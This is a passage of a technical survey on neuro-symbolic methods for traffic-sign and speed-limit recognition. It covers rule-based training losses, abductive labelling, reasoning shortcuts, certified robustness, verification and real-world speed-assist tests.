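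*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this implication bias and demonstrates it in a small experiment. The data had four groups of points, each with its own colour and shape, and the only rule was that blue things are circles. The network began with correct colours, but after training with the rule it no longer classified anything as blue. When the rule was reversed, so that circles are blue, the network got shapes wrong even though it had labels for them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same failure and calls it worst where rules provide most of the supervision.

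He et al. give less weight to pictures with a low penalty, either by ignoring them or by squaring each penalty. With squaring, about 7,800 of the ordinary pictures above, instead of 45, would match the one violation. This protects the detection of real 85 signs, but it does not determine whether retraining lowers the network's confidence in the 85 or makes it detect a motorway that isn't there.

That choice needs supervision from outside the rule. If the road type comes from a map and training cannot change it, b is fixed at 0 on an urban street, and the penalty acts only on "limit 85", now with a gradient of 10. A label for the road type has a weaker effect. At equal weight, the label "not a motorway" adds a gradient of only 1.11 on b, against the penalty's −4.74, so "motorway" at first continues to rise. Even with a fixed road type, the penalty is as low for 45 as for 35, so only a label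 for the sign itself can show which is right.

### Two traffic-sign networks trained with rules

Networks that learn from rules and full labels together avoid most of this ambiguity. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad present one of them, Robust Logic-infused Deep Learning (RLDL), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It builds on their earlier work on learned stop-sign rules. The program Aleph again learns the rules from examples, with one rule for each sign, such as "a red circle is a no-passing sign". But the rules now act on a neural network, which outputs a class, a shape and a colour.

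For each rule, the program combines the probabilities of the class, shape and colour in that rule. Suppose these are 0.8 for "no passing", 0.7 for "circle" and 0.9 for "red". Product logic multiplies them to get 0.50, and Gödel logic takes the smallest, 0.7. The penalty is 1 minus the highest result across all rules. If this rule has the highest result, the penalty is 0.50 with product logic and 0.3 with Gödel logic. With Gödel logic, the penalty's entire gradient goes to the smallest of the three probabilities, here the one for "circle".

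The program keeps the best-fitting rule, even if that rule describes the wrong sign. If the network confidently reports a speed limit sign as a red octagonal stop sign, the penalty is therefore near zero. The labels prevent the network from learning such errors, because every training picture was labelled with its correct class, shape and colour, and the penalty was added to the usual losses for all three.

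The team trained RLDL on 1,650 pictures of eleven signs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and compared it with the same three-output network trained without the rule penalty. They tested both on ordinary signs and on five published sets of altered signs, whose alterations included stickers, dirt and shadows. Averaged over ten training runs, the Gödel version was slightly better than the baseline on ordinary stop signs and much better on altered ones, and the product version fell between the two. None of the alterations was designed to defeat the rules. Shape and colour cannot distinguish one speed limit from another, so the gain for stop signs does not carry over to a 35 sign misread as 45.

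NeuroShield, a classifier by Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues, covers all 43 GTSRB signs and uses attribute detectors that share one backbone. Its hand-written rules give each sign a shape, colours, a symbol and a category. The main rule penalty multiplies the probabilities of the required attributes, each with an adjustable weight, divides the product by the probability of the sign, caps the result at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. With a single attribute at 0.1 and the sign at 0.9, the gradients are −10 for the attribute and +1.11 for the sign. Training therefore pushes the attribute's probability up nine times as hard as it pushes the sign's probability down. This is reasonable when a label guarantees the sign, but it would be a poor choice on unlabelled frames.

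Another term in NeuroShield's loss rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all signs with the same attributes, and the paper gives speed limit signs as an example of such a group. For a 50 sign, this term penalises a confident, correct "limit 50", and only the ordinary loss rewards the right number. The paper does not report accuracy for speed limits separately.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. FGSM changes the picture in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and is the stronger attack. Both could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

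| Training | Ordinary pictures | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 98.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary pictures, with rules | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| FGSM attacks | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| FGSM attacks, with rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| PGD attacks | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| PGD attacks, with rules | 98.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

The FGSM rows are the reliable ones. The fifth row is the unreliable baseline mentioned earlier, and its figures suggest a problem beyond a failed training run. The network is right on 4.5% of ordinary pictures but 38.7% of attacked ones. Its accuracy should not be higher under attack, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

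Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do not describe any attack that took the rules into account. The lack of one matters little for these figures, because NeuroShield's rules act only during training and the attacker only has to change the class. It would matter a great deal if a carmaker checked the class against the attribute outputs, since an attacker would then try to change both together.

### Labels made by abduction

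Abductive learning gives the network corrected symbols to train on instead of a penalty. The network first assigns a symbol to each part of the input. If the symbols break a rule, a program looks for positions where a change would restore consistency, blanks them, and has a logic solver fill them in. If several corrections are possible, the program uses a distance measure to pick one, for instance the one that changes the fewest symbols. The network then trains on the corrected symbols as if a person had supplied them, and the process repeats.

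Finding which outputs are wrong is the slow step, as in the earlier searches. Any combination of the 81 cells in a Sudoku grid could be wrong, which gives 2⁸¹ possible sets of errors, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. According to *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, the standard search may query the rules more than a billion times for a single puzzle.

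Abductive Reflection, the method that paper introduced in December 2024, trains the network to predict its own errors. An extra output layer marks each symbol as 0 (keep) or 1 (probably wrong). The program deletes the marked symbols and calls the solver once to fill the gaps. In training, the extra layer's reward equals the improvement in consistency after the deletions. Deleting everything would always remove the conflict, so a penalty discourages the network from keeping less than 80% of its symbols. Neither the reward nor the penalty needs labels. With correct solutions for only 2,000 of the 20,000 training puzzles, the method solved 94.7% of the typed test puzzles.

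The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test grids that each method solved without a single mistake.

| Method | Typed digits | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 55.6 | – |
| SATNet, which learns the rules itself | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| Logic solver, after a digit reader if needed | 100 | 67.8 |
| Abductive Reflection | 97.4 | 77.8 |
| Abductive Reflection, pretrained digit reader | – | 93.5 |

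The network is a hindrance on typed puzzles, because the solver alone is always right and takes only slightly longer, at 0.227 seconds for the whole test compared with 0.217 with the network. With a slower solver, the network saved much more time, cutting the total from 106 seconds to 32. Handwritten puzzles are different because the solver has to use whatever the digit reader gives it. The digit reader was right on 99.6% of digits, but its chance of reading 81 in a row correctly is only about 72%, and one wrong digit can leave the puzzle without a solution.

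The paper also tested the simpler method of deleting the 20% of symbols the network was least confident about. This caught 83% of the errors, compared with 99% for the trained layer, and solved only 64.3% of the handwritten grids.

Sudoku is an easy case for abduction, though, because its rules tie every cell to twenty others and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Once the errors are gone, the rules determine the right digits. The invented state's rules, by contrast, allow seven speed limits on an urban street, from 15 to 45. If the program blanks the reading of 85, the solver can offer any of them, so the choice depends on the network's own probabilities, which were 73% for 35 and 27% for 45. Abduction can produce a reliable label for a sign only when it has another source for the number, such as a map entry or several clear frames of the same sign.

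### Choosing frames for people to label

People can read the sign itself, so their labels do not depend on the rules. But a fleet of cars records far more frames than anyone could label, and the rules can help choose which ones to label. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) does this with assertions, short programs that examine a model's inputs and outputs and return a severity score. One assertion flags a car that disappears from a video and reappears a moment later, and another flags camera and LiDAR boxes that do not match.

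Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The team checked 50 flagged cases per assertion and found that 88% to 100% contained a real model error, depending on the assertion. Some of these errors were in the top 6% of outputs by confidence, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them. These percentages do not measure how many errors the assertions missed.

When several assertions flag thousands of frames, the team's algorithm chooses which to label. It spreads the first batch evenly over the assertions. After retraining, it measures how much less often each assertion fires and takes more frames from those with the largest drops, where labels are presumably helping most. It also reserves a quarter of each batch for random picks across all the assertions. If no assertion's firing falls by at least 1%, the algorithm switches to an ordinary selection method. On a video of a street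 at night, it reached the target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than random selection or selection by uncertainty. On heart recordings, where there was only one assertion, it did about as well as selection by uncertainty.

The error detection rules of Xi and colleagues could supply more speed limit cases in the same way. The labelled set should also include frames that no rule flagged, since the rules will not catch a 35 misread as 45.

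Kang and colleagues also generated labels without people. If an object has one class in most frames and another in a few, the program gives it the majority class throughout. It can also add a missing box by averaging the boxes in nearby frames. Training on 750 flagged and 250 random frames with such labels raised the night-street model's score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. The majority rule would correct a speed limit sign whose reading is mostly 35 but occasionally 85 because of glare. It would not correct the error if tape on the sign produced 85 in every frame, and if 85 appeared in most frames, it would overwrite the few correct readings.

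### Satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts

A network can also satisfy every rule and give the right final answer while its concepts mean something other than intended, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic analysis of these shortcuts and traced them to four conditions. A later overview lists these as the rules, the range of training examples, the loss and the design of the network.

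The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network learns from pictures labelled only "stop" or "go", and a logic program derives the action from the concepts the network outputs. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. Every action is still correct, so training doesn't fix the mistake. Engineers then put the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. In an emergency with a pedestrian on the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the program lets the ambulance drive on.

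The mistake already existed, but only the new rule exposed it. A backdoor can similarly remain hidden by rules that block its output. The system's explanations are also wrong, because it would cite a red light as its reason for stopping for a pedestrian.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured the effect with a set of tests called rsbench. One test uses computer-generated street scenes in which a system must choose among four actions using 21 concepts. DeepProbLog achieved an F1 score of 0.80 for the actions but only 0.49 for the concepts. Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, scored 0.82 and 0.46. When the team changed the traffic rules to those for an ambulance in an emergency, the action scores fell to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks, exposing a problem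 that could not be seen in the action scores under the original rules.

rsbench can also count the possible shortcuts before any training takes place. If three handwritten bits determine an answer by AND, which is true only when all three are 1, there are six ways to assign the concepts that always give the right answer. One is correct, and the other five put the bits in a different order. For XOR, which is true when an odd number of bits are 1, there are 24, because the network can also read two of the bits the wrong way round. With only one training example instead of all eight, the 24 become 192.

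*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The permitted-value rule and the urban cap have such symmetries because they treat the seven limits from 15 to 45 alike, and also the five from 50 to 70. A network can therefore swap numbers within each group without breaking either rule. Only one of the 7! × 5! = 604,800 such one-to-one assignments is correct. A network that read every sign as 35 would also pass. The map rule breaks the symmetry, because a 35 read as 45 conflicts with the map.

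A sign classifier trained on thousands of labelled signs is unlikely to scramble its numbers like this. The danger arises when developers use only the rules to retrain it on a much larger set of unlabelled frames.

### Remedies and their cost

Marconato and colleagues compare about ten remedies and conclude that none suits every case. The table covers the ones most relevant to road scenes.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
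|---|---|---|
| Labels for the concepts | show directly what each concept means | expensive; in the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts |
| A few typical examples of each concept | tie the concept to pictures that resemble them | needs concepts that form distinct visual groups |
| Additional rules | remove the symmetry | needs an expert, and a suitable true rule may not exist |
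| A second task with the same concepts | excludes assignments that suit only one task | needs labels for both tasks, and the wrong pair leaves shortcuts |
| Reconstructing the picture from the concepts | keeps the network from merging different things | impractical for complex street scenes |
| Processing each object separately | keeps the network from mixing up objects | needs reliable boxes around the objects |

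Training the network on a second task can remove shortcuts, depending on the task. A network that learns only the sums of two digits may confuse the digits if the training set lacks some combinations. In the overview's example, also training it to predict which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut, while also training it to predict the product of the digits removes all shortcuts.

Shortcuts remain hard to remove in driving tasks, even with concept labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that typical examples reduced shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam pictures, but according to the overview, neither these nor full concept labels eliminated shortcuts there. In rsbench's street scenes, a network of a different design that received concept labels for about 700 pictures reached a concept score of only 0.61.

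Large pretrained models could supply concept labels more cheaply, though they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) found that fine-tuning such models on the rsbench street scenes helped them recognise concepts in unfamiliar pictures, but they struggled to learn the traffic rules from examples. This favours using the model to recognise the objects and a logic program to apply the rules.

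If some shortcuts remain, developers can still find out which concepts to distrust. A method called bears trains five to ten versions of the network and encourages them to satisfy the rules in different ways. The versions agree on concepts that the rules and data determine, but on others, one version may report a pedestrian and another a red light. People can then label those disputed concepts first, which takes fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single network's confidence. The drawback is that developers must train and run several networks.

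### Learning an outdated rule

Automatic correction assumes that the rule is right. When the invented state raised its urban cap from 45 to 50 on 1 July, a program that still used the old cap flagged correct readings of 50. If that program also makes training labels, it replaces each 50 with the most probable permitted value, perhaps 45, and trains the network on thousands of mislabelled pictures.

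The flags then disappear, which looks like success. When an engineer later updates the cap, the network still reads 50 as 45, and no flag appears because both the old and new caps allow 45. Correcting that one line in the rules before the retraining would have solved the problem, but retraining on the outdated cap put the error into the network's weights.

Outdated maps can do the same in a more dangerous direction. If the map still lists 45 on a street where the limit is now 35, a program that takes its labels from the map will label a correctly read 35 as 45. At the conflict rates in the earlier example, a developer who always used the map's value would mislabel 59% of the flagged frames. Correct labels for other 35 signs would reduce the damage, but a developer who retrained mainly on flagged frames would lose much of that protection.

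Kang and colleagues' automatic labels could teach a network an outdated rule in this way, although their experiments did not include one. The safest policy is to use rules to select the frames and have people label them. Where that costs too much, each automatic label should record the name and version of the rule or map entry used to produce it. If the rule turns out to be wrong, engineers can remove its labels and retrain from a copy of the network saved before it was trained on them, since deleting the labels does not undo what the network has learned.

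The pattern of flags can also reveal an outdated rule before any retraining. If one rule suddenly starts to flag confident readings of 50 all over the state on 1 July, the law has probably changed, since the network would not change overnight. The program should then stop making labels from that rule until someone has checked the signs.

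## Testing the whole system and judging its safety

Most of the experiments above tested one part of a system, such as a set of rules, a group of detectors or a way of retraining. A reviewer judging a car's safety needs results for the complete system, with the same network, rules, map and thresholds that customers will get.

### A test plan

Four measures describe how well such a system works:

- the detection rate, which is the share of wrong readings that the check flags;
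- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct readings that it flags;
- accuracy after correction, which is the share of signs at which the car ends up with the right limit;
- dangerous errors missed, which is the share of signs at which the car accepts too high a limit without a flag.

The detection rate alone can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose two checks are each tested on 100 misread 35 mph signs on city streets. The first misses 10 errors, all signs that the network read as 45 mph. The second misses 20, all read as 30 mph. The second check has a lower detection rate but is safer, because the errors it misses only make the car drive too slowly.

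| Test | What the testers do | Main measures | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural faults | drive past clean, dirty, faded and badly lit signs | all four, counted per sign | how often ordinary driving produces a wrong limit |
| Attacks on the network alone | alter signs or plant a backdoor, ignoring the rules | detection, accuracy after correction | the check exposes attackers who do not know about it |
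| Informed attackers | attack with full knowledge of the rules, detectors and thresholds | dangerous errors missed | the system withstood these attackers for a stated amount of effort |
| Corrupted context | combine genuine and misread signs with old maps, wrong road types or a shifted position | false alarms, accuracy after correction, dangerous errors missed | how the system performs with a map of a given quality |
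| Rule-obeying errors | count the wrong readings in all the other tests that break no rule | share of all errors, dangerous errors missed | how much the rules leave to other safeguards |

Testers should fix all settings before they begin. Gürel and colleagues picked the best β for KEMLP separately for each results table, which a carmaker cannot do for an attack it has not yet seen. Testers should also repeat each test with the check switched off, since a good result may come from the network alone.

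Attacks that ignore the rules are useful mainly as a first trial. If the check misses these, there is little point in testing it against attackers who know the rules. Those attackers look for any wrong reading that passes the check, and they may try to cause false alarms until the driver switches the system off. Their success depends on how much effort they make, as Simonetto and colleagues' broader search showed. The test report should therefore state how many signs and attempts the attackers had and which methods they used.

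The most dangerous map error is one that agrees with the network's misreading. For example, the map may still list a limit of 45 on a street where the limit is now 35, and the network may misread the sign as 45. Random errors will seldom match like this, so tests with corrupted context need deliberately constructed cases in addition to random map errors.

Errors that break no rule need to be counted separately, because a check detects nearly all rule violations by design. A developer could truthfully report that the check flags 99% of violations even if most of the network's errors break no rule. In the earlier example, the network misread 100 signs showing 35, and 80 of them passed the check because they were read as 30 or 45. Since the rules can't detect such errors, people have to look at the signs to count them.

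A system that has withstood many attacks may still fail against the next one. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, have broken most defences supported only by experiments. Researchers therefore seek certified robustness, a proof that no alteration to the input up to a stated size can change the answer.

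### Certifying a group of detectors and its rules

Yang and colleagues' system resembles KEMLP. It has 25 networks, called sensors. Twelve recognise types of German road sign, and thirteen recognise attributes such as an octagonal border. A Markov logic network combines their outputs by giving a weight to every combination of true and false statements. The weight is higher if the sensors support the combination and if it obeys the rules. The probability of a stop sign is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the total weight of the combinations that include a stop sign and Z₂ is the total weight of all combinations.

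Twenty-five yes-or-no statements have about 34 million combinations. Yang and colleagues proved that checking the robustness of such a system is, in general, at least as hard as computing totals over these combinations. The problem is #P-hard, so no known method stays fast as the system grows. They therefore calculate bounds on the worst case instead of its exact value.

The calculation starts with the sensors. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages a sensor's answers. If the average is g and the noise has standard deviation σ, an attack of size C can only move the average to a value g′ within

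Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) ≤ g′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ).

Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. For g = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, an attack of size 0.12 keeps the average between 0.79 and 0.96. An attack of size 0.5 could push it down to 0.24, so this sensor alone could no longer guarantee the answer.

The next step works out how far such changes could move the final probability. Let ε_i be the change in sensor i's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and let λ_i be any number. Then

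ln(Z₁/Z₂) = (ln Z₁ + Σ λ_i ε_i) − (ln Z₂ + Σ λ_i ε_i),

because the added terms cancel. The largest possible value of the first bracket minus the smallest possible value of the second is an upper limit on the whole expression. These extremes are easy to find if each λ_i is at least 0 or at most −1, because both brackets then only rise or only fall as ε_i grows, so the extremes lie at the ends of its range. The program tries many values of λ and keeps the tightest limit. A lower limit works the same way. The method still needs the totals Z₁ and Z₂, so the rules have to be simple enough for a computer to add up.

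A small case shows how a rule can help. Suppose smoothing guarantees that a stop-sign sensor stays at or above 0.3 and a sensor for the word "STOP" stays at or above 0.9. The stop-sign sensor alone proves nothing, because 0.3 is below one half. With a rule of weight 3 that the word implies a stop sign, the lowest possible probability of a stop sign is

0.3e³ / (0.3e³ + 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1e³)) = 0.75,

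which is enough for a certificate. If the attack could also push the word sensor down to 0.3, the result would be only 0.37.

The calculation allows every sensor to take its worst value at the same time, so it covers attacks that fool several sensors together. KEMLP's accuracy theorem excludes such attacks because it assumes independent errors.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the program can prove the right answer. The table shows it as a percentage for 3,888 pictures of road signs, using the best noise level for each entry.

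| Size of attack | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed network without rules | 90.8 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 61.7 |
| Sensors with rules | 96.0 | 91.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |

The gain from the rules shrank from about five percentage points to less than one as the attack grew. The rules helped much more when the noise level was too low for the attack. With σ = 0.12 and an attack of 0.5, certified accuracy was zero without the rules and 73.2% with them. This would matter to a developer who had underestimated the attacker. Each certificate took 5.39 seconds to compute. Because smoothing relies on random samples, each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty.

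These attacks are very small. Their size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Those values usually run from 0 to 1, so changing a single colour value of one pixel from minimum to maximum is an attack of size 1. A strip of tape that turns 20 white pixels black changes 60 values by 1, so its size is √60, or about 7.7. None of these certificates covers an attack like McAfee's tape.

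The other detailed test used news about nine companies' shares, with the rule that prices on two successive days must match the reported percentage change. When an attack could shift every sensor's probability by up to 0.5, the rules raised certified accuracy from 94.7% to 100%, and when it could shift them by up to 0.9, from 38.4% to 58.8%. The team had no good way to certify the sensors for text, so it assumed these shifts, and the result covers only the reasoning step. Yang and colleagues report similar gains on a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs, for which they built rules by hand, and on sets of word images and pictures of primates. The paper's abstract counts five datasets, although the text names six.

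*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a set of labels instead of a single one. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of labelled pictures to choose sets that contain the right label with a stated probability, such as 90%. A sign reader might return "35 or 45", and the car could then use 35. An attack normally invalidates the guarantee because attacked pictures differ from the sample. COLEP calculates how far the probability could fall under an attack of limited size. It uses probabilistic circuits, which are arrangements of sums and products, to make the reasoning step exact and efficient.

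The paper's example is a speed limit sign that a network reads as a stop sign with probability 0.9, while a shape detector finds no octagon. The rule reduces the probability to 0.9 / (0.1e^w + 0.9), where w is the rule's weight. With w = 3 this is 0.31, but with w = 2 it is 0.55 and "stop sign" is still the more likely reading, so a true rule would not correct the error if its weight were too low. A reviewer should also check how large the sets are, since a set that includes every speed limit always contains the right one.

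### Using a network to state the requirement

Certificates of this kind show that an answer is stable near a particular picture. A carmaker might want to prove something broader, for example that the car brakes whenever a stop sign appears. Nobody can define "a stop sign appears" in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by letting another network define it. If f is the network that controls the car and g is a network trained only to detect stop signs, the requirement becomes

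if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every picture x.

The verifier translates both networks into equations, one for each neuron, and a solver then searches for a picture that breaks the requirement. If the solver proves that no such picture exists, the requirement holds for every possible input. If it finds one, engineers can inspect the picture to see what went wrong.

The proof depends on the accuracy of g. If g misses a stop sign behind a branch, the "if" part of the requirement is false, so the requirement counts as met even when the car drives on. If g mistakes a red poster for a stop sign, the solver may report an error even though the car behaved correctly. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different design. They suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks. This reduces shared mistakes but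 cannot rule them out, for the same reasons that separate detectors can fail together.

To test whether f named a sign correctly whenever g detected it, Xie and colleagues used three hidden layers of 12 neurons for f and three of 5 for g. They proved the requirement for every pair of sign networks, but found counterexamples for the handwritten-digit networks in all cases except one that ran out of time. They think the low resolution of the sign pictures, 16 by 16 pixels, explains the difference.

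These proofs could also have succeeded because g never answers "yes", which would make the requirement true for any f. They covered all inputs, including random noise, although nobody had trained the networks to agree on noise. A reviewer should therefore check how many real signs g detects before accepting such a proof.

The method can also restrict a proof to realistic pictures, meaning those that an autoencoder reproduces well. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its training pictures, and it reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. The counterexamples for handwritten digits were often just noise without this restriction but looked meaningful with it. However, a sign with tape on it may also count as unfamiliar, and the restricted proof would then not cover it.

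### Proofs for larger networks

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, handle much larger pictures by accepting approximate limits. Their driving example has two networks that receive the same dashcam picture. One estimates whether there is a red light or a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that an output obeys both rules is

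p = (1 − car) × (1 − red) × accelerate + brake.

Suppose the possible alterations to a picture leave "car" between 0.7 and 0.8, "red" between 0.3 and 0.4, "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9 and "accelerate" between 0.1 and 0.4. The quick method uses the least favourable value for each term, which gives a lower limit of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.612. It treats "brake" and "accelerate" as unrelated, although they always add up to 1. When "brake" is 0.6, "accelerate" must be 0.4, so the true minimum is 0.648. The limit is lower than necessary but still valid, and since it exceeds 0.5, the program can certify the picture.

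An exact method may have to try every combination of upper and lower values, up to 2ⁿ for n outputs. A quicker, approximate method passes the limits through the networks and the rules in one run. In a test on adding handwritten digits, a solver that handled the rules exactly could not finish a single case with five or six digits in 72 hours at the largest alteration. At a smaller alteration, it certified 78.3% of five-digit sums, only slightly more than the quick method's 76.7%.

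The driving test used 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R videos, with a fifth held back for testing. The two six-layer networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Each certificate took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to any colour value | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames certified (%) | 96.8 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 6.2 | 0 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, even the largest change here is smaller than one step in an ordinary digital picture, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. The zero means that the approximate limits had become too wide to prove anything, so it does not show that such a change would make the networks break the rules. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow proofs for larger changes.

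The certified property also does not rule out dangerous behavior. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, both rules hold and p equals 1. A certificate for that picture would prove that the two networks' outputs are reliably consistent with each other, even though they are dangerously wrong.

The three studies handled systems of very different sizes:

| Study | Input | Networks | What the proof covers |
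|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 16 × 16 pixels | two, with 36 and 15 hidden neurons in the sign test | every possible input |
| Yang and colleagues | road sign pictures | 25 | small changes to one picture, with 99.9% confidence |
| Manginas and colleagues | 240 × 320 pixels | two, with six layers each | tiny changes to one picture |

More recently, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study systems that recognise attributes such as colour and shape and then calculate the probability of each sign from them. They prove that an attack cannot change the final probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, so the reasoning step in this design adds no weakness of its own. Teso's example with two digits behaved differently because it discarded the forbidden combinations and rescaled the rest.

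Chen and Zhao also propose a way to tolerate wrong attributes, similar to error-correcting codes for digital messages. If every pair of signs differs in at least d attributes, the system can accept up to r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong attributes and still assign the picture to the nearest sign. A no-entry sign described as blue instead of red would still count as a no-entry sign if every other sign differed from it in at least three attributes. The method can't tolerate any wrong attributes for speed limit signs, because a 35 and a 45 differ only in the number, so d is 1 and r is 0.

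Nobody has a practical way to prove that a complete car is safe. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) calls end-to-end verification computationally intractable and recommends proving each part separately, under stated assumptions about the others. For a speed limit check, one proof might show that the car never accepts a limit above 45 mph on a street that the map lists as urban, assuming that the map is right. Someone then has to find evidence that the map is right. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) says that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

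### Speed limit displays on real roads

Road tests need no such assumptions, but they cover only the roads and conditions the cars encounter. In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published results for the intelligent speed assistance in three cars.

Besides accuracy by distance, which the EU test uses, Thatcham measured how often the display was right when the limit changed, ignoring delays of up to two seconds. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the figures for the worst and best cars:

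| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

With these figures, the MG would pass the EU's 90% requirement for total distance, even though it displayed the wrong limit at 25.7% of the changes. Those errors covered only 8.7% of the distance, so an average error lasted roughly a third as long as the average stretch between changes. For the BMW, an average error lasted about a sixth as long.

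A short error can still be serious if it occurs where a fast road enters a village. A test plan should therefore report both measures. Thatcham wants regulators to add the count taken where the speed limit changes to the approval test.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, said that systems should filter out readings outside the recognised limits for each market. This is the permitted-value rule, the simplest of the rules. Either the cars had no such rule or it did not control the display. A camera might correctly read a 5 mph sign at the entrance to a car park, but the car should not apply that limit to the public road.

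The published figures do not show how much a filter would improve the MG's 74.3%, because they do not include the share of errors that were illegal values. A filter would leave the car without a limit until the car found the right one, and the filter would still accept a false 40 in a 30 mph zone.

A second source does not guarantee good results either. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, says the MG ZS Hybrid combines map data with camera readings. If Thatcham's MG had the same system, its errors occurred despite the map. Thatcham lists map data, camera recognition and the way systems combine their sources as areas to improve. Euro NCAP had rated speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW's model range as "adequate" after a 60-mile drive and track tests. Its revised programme covers about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

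A check that makes errors or raises many false alarms could also lead drivers to switch off the system it is meant to protect. In a survey of more than 1,500 drivers by the consumer organisation Which?, 54% said they switched off at least one of five main driver-assistance features at least some of the time. The figure covers features such as lane keeping and automatic braking as well as speed assistance, so it does not measure how many drivers reject speed warnings.

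Thatcham's results come from ordinary driving, so they cannot show how these cars would respond to tampering. McAfee and researchers at Ben-Gurion University attacked commercial sign readers, using tape and projected images respectively, but they tested only a few devices. A carmaker cannot assume that a newer camera has the same weaknesses, or that it is free of them.

### A safety argument for the speed limit check

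A safety argument connects test results to a decision. It consists of a hazard, claims that, if true, mean the hazard is acceptably unlikely, evidence for each claim, and a list of what the evidence does not establish. For the invented state, the hazard is that a car on an urban street speeds up because it has accepted too high a speed limit.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car rejects any reading above 45 mph on a street mapped as urban | a test of all 17 labels with each road type | the map may list the street as rural, or the position may be wrong |
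| A false 40 or 45 on a 35 street seldom passes | tests with natural faults, informed attackers and old maps | streets where the map has no limit or still lists 45 |
| The car does not speed up while a limit is in dispute | simulation and track tests of the complete car | the driver may override the car |
| The rules and the map stay current | dated entries and a record of updates in each car | changes in the law or on the road that nobody has reported |

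Tests can cover the first claim completely, because the program makes a yes-or-no decision and there are few cases to try. The second claim is harder to support and requires a numerical estimate. Suppose the network misreads 2,000 of a million genuine signs, and 600 of these misreadings give a limit that is too high but still a legal value. If the map has the correct limit at 95% of the places where these 600 errors occur, the map rule catches 570 of them and leaves 30 dangerous errors per million signs.

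Those figures are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the network is no more likely to make such errors where the map is wrong. Roadworks may break this assumption because temporary signs, dust and outdated map entries occur together there. An attacker breaks it deliberately by choosing a street where the map has no limit. The argument should therefore include one figure for ordinary driving and a separate account of tampering.

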